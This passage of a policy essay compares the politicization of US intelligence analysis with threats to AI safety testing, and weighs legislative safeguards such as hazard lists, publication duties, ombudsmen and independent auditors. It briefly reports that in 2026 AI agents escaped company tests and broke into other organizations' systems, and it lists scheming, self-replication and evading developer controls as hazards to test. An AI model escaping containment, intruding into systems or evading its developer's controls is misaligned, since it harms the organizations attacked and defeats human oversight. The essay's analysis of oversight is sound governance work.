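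Gabbard also moved the council from CIA headquarters to her office's building, and a new group began reviewing sensitive assessments before the agencies discussed them. An extra review can catch mistakes, but this one let the director's staff object to a draft before any other agency could see it and record a dissent.

The assessment gave the administration's critics evidence but did not settle the policy. AEI's *The Politicization of Intelligence* (2025) reports that in May the Supreme Court blocked the deportation of one group of Venezuelans under the 1798 law until a lower court had ruled on its legality. Pielke pointed out that the administration could deport people under another statute or obtain different intelligence.

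### Dismissals and clearances through 2026

Most intelligence jobs, in government or with contractors, require a security clearance, so revoking one can end a career. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the clearances of 51 former officers who had spoken publicly about Russian election interference. In August 2025 Gabbard publicly revoked 37 more, including that of a widely respected expert on Russia, and accused the holders of politicizing or weaponizing intelligence. An officer who thinks a revocation is retaliation for whistleblowing can appeal to a panel, but the head of the agency can ignore its advice.

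These details come from Curlee, a critic of the administration. She also says it fired the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency over assessments of bomb damage in Iran that contradicted the president. The administration removed the head of the National Security Agency in spring 2025 without a formal explanation.

Ratcliffe, who now ran the CIA, used the language of the analytic standards to retract 19 finished reports on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism, violence against LGBT people and women's reproductive health. The agency said the reports did not meet standards of objectivity. Some may have been poor and needed correction, but Curlee says that Ratcliffe offered no evidence. Directive 203 does not require a leader who recalls a report to meet the standards of reasoning that its authors had to meet.

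Gabbard left in June 2026. Bill Pulte, who had no relevant experience, became acting director and began cutting staff. *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Pulte removed about 50 career and political employees in under a week. *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (CBS News, 2026) quotes a source who said that those affected had no tasks or outdated ones.

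Most of these people kept a job, and the office may well have been too large, but Trump's stated reason was partly political. *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026) quotes him as saying that many people in the office "shouldn't be there", referring to those who had worked under Biden and Obama. Career officers are supposed to serve presidents of both parties, so that standard made almost any experienced analyst suspect.

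The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as director in July, 51 to 47. According to a New York Times story relayed in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026), he set out to restore the office's traditional work and closed a team that Gabbard had created to declassify old files. By November he was asking some former staff to return, mainly people Pulte had sent back to their home agencies. The rules had not changed between June and November, so the analysts' security had depended on who was director.

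Some of the damage outlasted Pulte. In early November, Banco and Landay (2026) reported in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that intelligence sharing with Congress had slowed during Trump's second term and at times stopped, according to eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter. That weakens every safeguard that relies on Congress, because a committee cannot question an assessment it has not received.

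There are also signs that analysts censor themselves. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, said there was "absolutely evidence" that analysts hesitated to write on subjects they thought might be controversial, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. His party was preparing investigations, so he had a political interest in saying so. But in July, Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) noted that a survey of CIA staff also found that analysts worried political influence was compromising their objectivity.

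### Did the standards improve analysis?

The evidence that the rules worked is weak. Zulauf wrote in 2021 that "our surveys and evaluations show politicization is rare". He quotes Robert Cardillo, a senior intelligence official, who in 2010 called the reforms "game-changing". Both men had worked on the system they were praising, and neither statement comes with figures.

A survey can show whether analysts think their work is biased, and a review of finished reports can show whether analysts followed the rules, but neither shows whether the judgments were right. Analysts can describe their sources perfectly and still be wrong, and a group that shares a bias may not notice it, as the half of Zulauf's report on China suggests.

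The agencies could measure accuracy directly because the directive ties words to probabilities. If analysts called 200 events "likely" over five years and 140 of them (70 percent) happened, they used the word correctly. If only 80 (40 percent) happened, they were overconfident. Comparing such scores before and after 2007 would give much stronger evidence of whether the directive worked than the opinions of the people who ran the system. It would not prove that the directive caused an improvement, since training, technology and the subjects of the forecasts also changed.

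Congress has at least asked for better surveys. The December 2025 law requires an annual survey of the whole intelligence workforce. For two years, five agencies, not including the CIA, must also ask their own staff whether they see bias or politicization, which kinds of report are most prone to it, and whether they took their concerns to an ombudsman. The last question is especially useful because it could show how many problems never become complaints.

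In the Tren de Aragua case, the council kept its judgment under direct pressure from the director's office, whereas Curlee had given in to the general in Baghdad in 2005. This is some evidence that the standards helped. But the council's members were senior officials and Curlee was a junior analyst in a war zone, so the comparison cannot show how much.

### The case that analysts were the problem

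Officials in the Trump administration agree with John Gentry that the main bias came from inside the agencies. In an article for Centrum Balticum, Gentry argues that leaders such as John Brennan, who ran the CIA under Obama, spread it. They added diversity principles to the standards for rating employees, set up offices to monitor compliance, and published a magazine, *The Dive*, that he says taught staff how to think. Opponents learned to keep quiet. He regards leaks against Trump from 2016 to 2021 and in 2025 as political acts by staff.

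On this view, the safeguards protected the wrong people. An ombudsman or reviewer who shares the office culture will not see its assumptions as bias, and rules against dismissing analysts keep that culture in place. Gentry doubts that an agency can remove such a bias once established "short of a major purge".

The administration's best example is the CIA-led assessment that Russia had tried to help Trump win the 2016 election. Ratcliffe's review found that the agencies had rushed it, restricted access to the evidence too tightly, and included the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump, over the objections of senior analysts. Curlee accepts that these were real problems, but replies that a bipartisan Senate inquiry had supported the assessment and that a fair review did not require a criminal investigation of Brennan.

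Republican senators complain instead that the agencies moved into domestic affairs under Biden. In additional views attached to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), five of them object that the Homeland Security Department's intelligence office analyzed domestic terrorism with no foreign link and took part in a short-lived board on disinformation. The committee's bill would restrict such work. Lawmakers who openly limit what an agency may study are setting its priorities without dictating what its analysts find.

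Zulauf's report supports Gentry's argument better than most of Gentry's own examples do, because it describes analysts holding back work to avoid helping a president they opposed. But it also weakens the case for his pessimism about the safeguards, since Zulauf found the bias as an ombudsman inside the system. Zulauf also blamed political appointees, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the staff were the only problem.

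Bias among analysts would also call for a remedy other than firing. A director could have built on the FBI's disagreement with the Tren de Aragua judgment by asking skeptics to challenge it and publishing their case beside the original. After the administration fired the people who wrote the judgment, the remaining analysts knew which conclusion to avoid, but not what error to correct. Gentry himself writes that Trump has not made clear whether he wants to restore apolitical service or punish his enemies.

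### Lasting records and removable people

The safeguards worked best when they left a record that someone else could check. Zulauf could show that officials had misrepresented the agencies' views because he could compare their speeches with the written assessments. The council's judgment survived because it was in writing, and when the emails about rewriting it became public, they showed why Kent had wanted a change.

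Standard formats can also help readers spot a document that has skipped the usual checks. On July 16, 2026, Trump alleged in a televised address that China had interfered in the 2020 election, and the White House released intelligence files to support him. One was a three-page CIA note alleging that the Chinese Communist Party had resolved in 2018 to defeat him. Curlee noticed that it lacked a date, serial number, authoring office, description of its sources and the required language about probability. A more equivocal CIA note on Venezuela in the same release had all of these. Their absence gave readers reason not to treat the China note as a finished assessment, though it does not prove the note false. The agencies had agreed that Beijing did not intend to affect the election.

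However, a record helps only if someone outside the chain of command sees it. The Tren de Aragua assessment became public through a leak and an information request, and neither Curlee nor Just Security mentions any inquiry by an ombudsman. The 2021 report reached the Senate because Ratcliffe allowed it to be sent.

The safeguards for people were much weaker. The council's acting chair followed the analytic standards and still lost his post, because the standards covered his writing and not his employment. The director can dismiss the ombudsman and may also be the subject of a complaint. The ombudsman therefore has to rely on the director's restraint or, like Zulauf, be ready to resign.

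Congress has been more willing to protect the rules for analysis than the analysts themselves. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would write Directive 203 into law, so a director could no longer weaken it alone. It would also require agencies to tell the intelligence committees when they refer a current or former employee for prosecution, and to give whistleblowers guidance within seven days on how to approach Congress securely. But in May 2026 the committee voted 9 to 8, along party lines, against an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden that would have restored broader whistleblower protections from earlier versions of the bill. The bill the committee approved would do little more to protect analysts from losing their jobs over an unwelcome assessment.

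## Ways to protect a testing agenda

The rules for intelligence analysis have protected analysts' written judgments better than the analysts themselves. AI testers have even less protection than the analysts. No American law sets out CAISI's duties, and a British prime minister could stop UK AISI from publishing. Members of Congress, research groups and one AI company have proposed remedies, and the intelligence agencies' experience suggests others. The table matches seven possible arrangements to the decisions officials can use to steer testing.

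| Arrangement | Decisions it protects |
|---|---|
| A minimum list of hazards in law | Which hazards |
| A share of testing time that officials cannot direct | Which hazards, which models |
| A duty to publish results or the reason for withholding them | What the agency publishes |
| Recorded dissent and an ombudsman | What counts as a dangerous result, how the findings are worded |
| Removal only for cause | How the findings are worded, what the agency publishes |
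| Several testers with separate funders | Who tests, and with what money; what counts as a dangerous result |
| The same test for domestic and foreign models | Which models, what counts as a dangerous result |

None of these measures would make anyone act on a finding. That requires a legal power to order changes, and three proposals in Congress would create one.

### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

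In August 2026, a group of senators asked the administration which agencies and officials were responsible for judging the risk of AI models, and whether outside experts could take part (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). By early December, members of Congress had proposed three answers. Representative Lori Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Maloy is the only Republican among the five. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

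| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a model must meet | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |

The July version of FRONTIER, which Trahan has since changed, shows how a bill can divide control of the testing agenda. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), Congress would define the catastrophic risks. A new under secretary of commerce would write the detailed rules and license private verification organizations, and each of the largest developers would hire one. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary, and the summary mentions no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The secretary could not fire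 a verification organization, but it would depend on the under secretary for its license and on the developer for payment.

SAFE AI would end the developer's control over the testers by making the testers government staff. They would work under a Commerce Secretary whom the president can dismiss at any time. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in early 2027, regular testing would begin in the second half of 2028, and the president who takes office in January 2029 would inherit a testing agenda only a few months old.

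### A minimum list of hazards

A law could list the hazards that public testers must examine in every leading model at least once a year. Officials could add hazards to the list, but only the legislature could remove them. This would prevent an agency from leaving a listed hazard untested and treating the lack of findings as evidence of safety.

Several bills contain parts of this idea. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing by the Energy Department (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The bill's text, reproduced by Congress.wiki, calls for an analysis of test results that covers weapons potential, self-replication, "scheming behaviors" and automated AI development. A later bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can develop their own successors,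 according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. If passed, either bill would return to the federal agenda some of the loss-of-control risks that were dropped from CAISI's mission.

Whoever writes the list can also steer the agenda. The July version of FRONTIER covers three kinds of danger: help with a mass-casualty or cyber weapon, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and escape from its developer's or user's control. A danger counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. A hiring model that wrongly rejected a million applicants would not count because it would injure nobody and damage no property. As with the EU's list, a hazard left out at the start could stay out for years, and officials could cite the law as a reason for ignoring it.

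Testing for each hazard on the list takes staff and money. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released in June 2026, would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) puts the center's current funding at $15 million, while other accounts put it at $10 million. With either amount, and no new money, the center would have too little to test a long list of hazards thoroughly.

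Officials could also get around the law with brief tests, such as giving an unwelcome hazard two days a year. To expose this, the law could require the agency to publish how many weeks it spent on each hazard and what share of known flaws its method catches. Testers can measure that share by planting flaws in a model and counting how many a second team finds.

### Testing time that officials cannot direct

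Lawmakers cannot list a danger that nobody has foreseen, so an agency could reserve part of its testing time for subjects its staff choose, on condition that the staff publish their choices and reasons.

The following example is illustrative. An agency has 100 tester-weeks and two hazards, one that officials favor and one that they neglect. Each hazard has one hidden flaw, and *t* weeks of testing find it with probability

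1 − e^(−*t*/50).

| Weeks on favored hazard | Weeks on neglected hazard | Chance of finding the favored hazard's flaw | Chance of finding the neglected hazard's flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Testers find the easiest flaws early, so each extra week on the same hazard adds less. Moving 20 weeks from the favored hazard to the neglected one lowers the chance of finding the favored hazard's flaw by about 0.07 and raises the chance for the neglected one by 0.33. The reserve is therefore worthwhile if the neglected hazard's expected harm is more than 0.07/0.33, or about a fifth, of the favored one's. Expected harm is the chance that the flaw exists multiplied by the damage it would do if nobody found it.

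Officials can justify the reserve without knowing the exact ratio. Suppose they think the neglected hazard is a tenth as harmful as the favored one but admit a 15 percent chance that it is equally harmful. The average ratio is then 0.85 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 1, or about 0.24, so the reserve is worth having even though they are probably right that the favored hazard is more harmful.

The result depends on several assumptions. Testers are equally good at finding both flaws, nobody has looked for either before, the staff spend the reserve on the neglected hazard, and someone fixes every flaw they find. Changing these assumptions changes the answer:

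- If the neglected flaw is harder to find, so that 200 replaces 50 in its formula, 20 weeks find it only 10 percent of the time. The reserve then pays only if the neglected hazard's expected harm is at least 70 percent of the favored one's.
- If developers ignore half of the findings on the neglected hazard, the threshold doubles to about 40 percent.
- If the agency has only 25 tester-weeks and reserves five, the threshold is 67 percent. With 200 weeks and a reserve of 40, it is 4 percent.

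A large institute can probably set aside a reserve more easily than a small center, because a small center that has barely begun to examine its main hazard still learns a lot from each additional week on it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes an institution that would give researchers some of this freedom. The Commerce Department would sponsor a federally funded research and development center, a laboratory that the government pays for and an outside organization runs. The proposal cites experts who found that the best sponsors set only the research objectives and leave the methods to the laboratory. This protects the laboratory's methods better than its choice of which hazards to test. But one such center, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, can also propose missions to NASA, which is closer to letting testers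 raise a risk that nobody asked about.

A small version of the laboratory might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a larger one, the Federation of American Scientists points to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent centers took about 18 months to set up. The laboratory could lose some of its freedom, as the Energy Department's laboratories did when the department tightened its oversight after concerns about their management. People then complained of micromanagement. The AI laboratory would also help Commerce promote American exports, so its staff would have the same reason as CAISI's to dislike a bad result for an American model.

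### A duty to publish the result or the reason

An agency could list every test in a public register before the test begins, along with the type of hazard and the developer's country. Within 90 days of finishing a test, it would either publish the report or say which official withheld it, why, and when the next review will be. If NIST had kept such a register, the public would know who withheld the Arlington report and why, and would have learned of the June 2026 pause without a leak.

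The July version of FRONTIER has similar rules for other documents. Large developers would publish redacted audit reports. If the Commerce Secretary restricted a model, the order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Anthropic and its customers had no such protections in June 2026. But these rules cover only audits and orders, so officials could still withhold the results of CAISI's own tests.

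Some details, such as working attacks and test questions, must stay secret. A register can leave them out and still list the test, with an entry such as "cyber test, American developer, withheld until the flaw is fixed, next review March 1". If even that entry would help an attacker, the agency could give it to a congressional committee instead of publishing it.

Officials may still cite national security to withhold any report they dislike. An outside inspector with the necessary clearance could read the withheld reports and publish how many concern models from each country. If the agency had withheld 28 of 30 reports on American models and 2 of 10 on Chinese ones, legislators could ask whether confidentiality agreements or something else explained the difference.

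The publication rule would take staff time, and companies that now volunteer their models for testing might stop doing so. Congress could keep them from withdrawing by making access compulsory, which is one reason to pass the rule together with a testing law. Officials could keep a test off the register by calling it informal, so the rule would have to cover any work for which a developer gave the agency special access.

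### Recorded dissent and an ombudsman

Intelligence agencies can record a dissent from a joint assessment, and AI testers could do the same. A dissent would often concern the threshold for alarm or the report's headline. If a director sets the threshold at twenty workable weapons plans out of thirty and a chemist on the team would set it at eight, the report could include the chemist's reasons. Recording a dissent takes little work, but testers will not do it if they expect to lose their jobs, and a team that shares one outlook may have no dissenters. Nobody outside the agency will see a dissent in a report that it never releases.

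An ombudsman for testers would need more independence than the intelligence agencies' ombudsman, whom the director can dismiss. The head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, could appoint the AI ombudsman for a fixed term, and the ombudsman could then send findings straight to Congress. Paying the ombudsman and a small staff would have a modest cost, but the office, like its intelligence counterpart, would depend on people being willing to complain. FRONTIER's July version gives the GAO the related task of reporting each year on whether the private verifiers are independent of the AI industry, but the summary includes no such check on their independence from the government.

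The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI whose director would by law be the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could place warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing. This would let testers alert the president to dangers that no one had asked about. However, a director who values that access may hesitate to jeopardize it by reporting unwelcome findings, and the proposal would increase the testers' influence more than their independence.

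### Removal only for cause

Congress could give the head of a testing agency a six-year term and allow dismissal only for neglect or misconduct. An official who disliked a finding could then no longer threaten the head with dismissal to get it reworded or withheld.

In the United States, such a law might not survive in court. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter* and *Loper Bright*, have limited the independence and expertise of federal agencies. *Slaughter* arose after Trump fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission whom a law protected from removal without cause. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. Congress might have more success protecting technical staff, who do not make policy. It could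 also require the president to explain a dismissal to Congress in writing, which would at least leave a record.

Job protection protects a lazy or biased director as well as an honest one. It also doesn't protect the testing agenda if officials can move the work elsewhere. Trump's June 2026 order gave the new cyber benchmark to other agencies without dismissing anyone at CAISI. Congress would therefore have to set the center's duties in law, as well as its director's term. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* shows that the June draft would have established CAISI in law, but with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary.

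Testers who work for a contracted laboratory or private auditor have a different kind of protection because no minister can fire them directly, but the government can still decline to renew the laboratory's contract or withdraw the auditor's license.

### Several testers with separate funders

A hazard that one tester neglects may interest another, provided that the same person does not pay both. The clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026 is meant to create such a group of testers and keep them independent of the companies they examine. It would work in three steps:

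1. The clearinghouse accredits auditing firms that meet minimum standards.
2. AI companies that opt in pay fees, which finance the auditors.
3. The clearinghouse decides which auditor examines which company.

The last step, in which the clearinghouse assigns the auditors, matters most. Suppose there are five auditors, one of them lenient, and five companies that all prefer an easy audit. If the companies choose, all five may hire the lenient auditor, but if the clearinghouse assigns auditors at random, each company has only a one-in-five chance of getting that one.

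Most current plans let AI companies choose their own evaluators. FRONTIER's July version would have the largest developers hire their own verifiers. The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the results (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). That condition would bar payment for favorable results, but an evaluator who wants next year's contract would still have a reason to be lenient.

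The clearinghouse also has weaknesses. A company that expects to do badly can choose not to opt in, and whoever appoints the clearinghouse's leaders could steer every auditor at once by deciding which firms qualify. Having more testers also duplicates work and gives more people access to dangerous unreleased models.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether a new industry of private assessors is necessary. It argues that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. Government testing would be more independent of the companies, but a government that wants good news about its national champions also has a stake in the results. Using both government and private testers would cost more, but each could expose what the other missed.

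States could add more testers. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs calls SAFE AI "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Under such a law, California could require tests for a hazard that the federal government had dropped. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from adding their own rules on independent verification of catastrophic risks, but the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place.

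The *International AI Safety Report* offers a way to protect how findings are worded. Britain commissioned it and provides its secretariat, and governments nominate members of its advisory panel, but the independent experts who write it control its content, so ministers cannot delete sentences they dislike. Producing such a report is cheap compared with running a laboratory, but the experts review existing research and do not test models, so they have little evidence on hazards that nobody has paid to study. Their chair, Yoshua Bengio, also helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code, so the two documents look like separate opinions but are partly the work of the same person.

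### The same test for domestic and foreign models

A law could require a testing agency to run the same published procedure on the public version of every model with more than a certain number of users, and to report all the results together. Officials could then no longer publicize only foreign models' flaws. The main cost would be staff time and usage fees.

The Great American AI Act would have had CAISI's director oversee assessments of AI systems from both the United States and its competitors, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Assessing both groups does not guarantee that they get the same tests or the same publicity, so a law would have to require that too.

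Rules that look neutral can also produce lopsided information. The July version of FRONTIER applies to any developer in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. But only a developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier. Chinese startups such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai would probably fall below those thresholds. The public would then get more independent checks on American models than on Chinese ones, the reverse of the imbalance in CAISI's reports.

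Giving every model the same test can be unfair in other ways. Officials could pick tasks that domestic models do well on, or compare an open-weight model without filters to a commercial product with several. Testers can reduce these problems by choosing tasks before they see any scores and testing each open-weight model with and without common filters. A developer might also recognize the testers' accounts and give them a better-behaved version, so testers should buy access anonymously.

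### Whose priorities independent testers would follow

Most of these arrangements move power from officials to unelected experts. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organizations have already taken over decisions that belong to the public. In their view, both groups justify their own risk limits with an arms race with China and "speculative" dangers to human existence, and have redefined engineering terms, including "red-teaming", until the terms no longer guarantee much.

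Their argument draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr distinguished between measuring a risk and deciding how much of it to accept, and thought that a technologist's job in a democracy was only to measure. He also separated societal risk, the chance of one event that kills many people, from individual risk, a single person's chance of dying in a given year. He observed that autocratic governments and armed forces give too much weight to societal risk, while democracies consider both. On this view, an agenda limited to mass-casualty weapons and runaway AI reflects a political choice, even if every test on it is sound.

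The critique is now weaker on loss of control. In 2026 AI agents escaped from company tests and broke into other organizations' systems, so it is hard to call the whole subject speculative, although the escapes do not show how likely the worst outcomes are. The complaint about who decides has held up better, because Anthropic has drafted a bill listing the hazards for which it could itself be regulated. The bill would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, and only if the harm would exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson had already told Politico that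 the draft reflected proposals the company had been advocating to federal and state lawmakers since June.

Advocacy groups want to take that power from the companies. In a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), they asked Congress to let the government set binding standards and to require independent audits. The signatories include Consumer Reports and Common Cause, but also the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaign on catastrophic risks from AI. Independent auditors could still come mainly from groups focused on catastrophic risks, and they might be less interested in discrimination than in deception. Requiring the clearinghouse to accredit specialists in both, and to take funding from several sources, would help prevent that imbalance.

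Dividing responsibility could answer much of the objection. The legislature would choose the minimum list of risks to test and the acceptable level of risk, ministers could add priorities, and testers would control the methods, the findings and a limited reserve of testing time. Voters could then remove the people who made the value judgments, while testers would be protected from dismissal for reporting what they found.

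None of the three bills divides the work quite this way. FRONTIER's July version comes close to reversing the roles on the hardest question, which is whether a model's risk is acceptable. It treats a model as acceptable if the expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk, and a verifier hired by the developer would judge whether the developer's precautions meet that standard. Starr would have left that judgment to elected officials. For nuclear power, he proposed a ceiling of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which the public could debate. Congress has not yet debated a comparable figure for AI.
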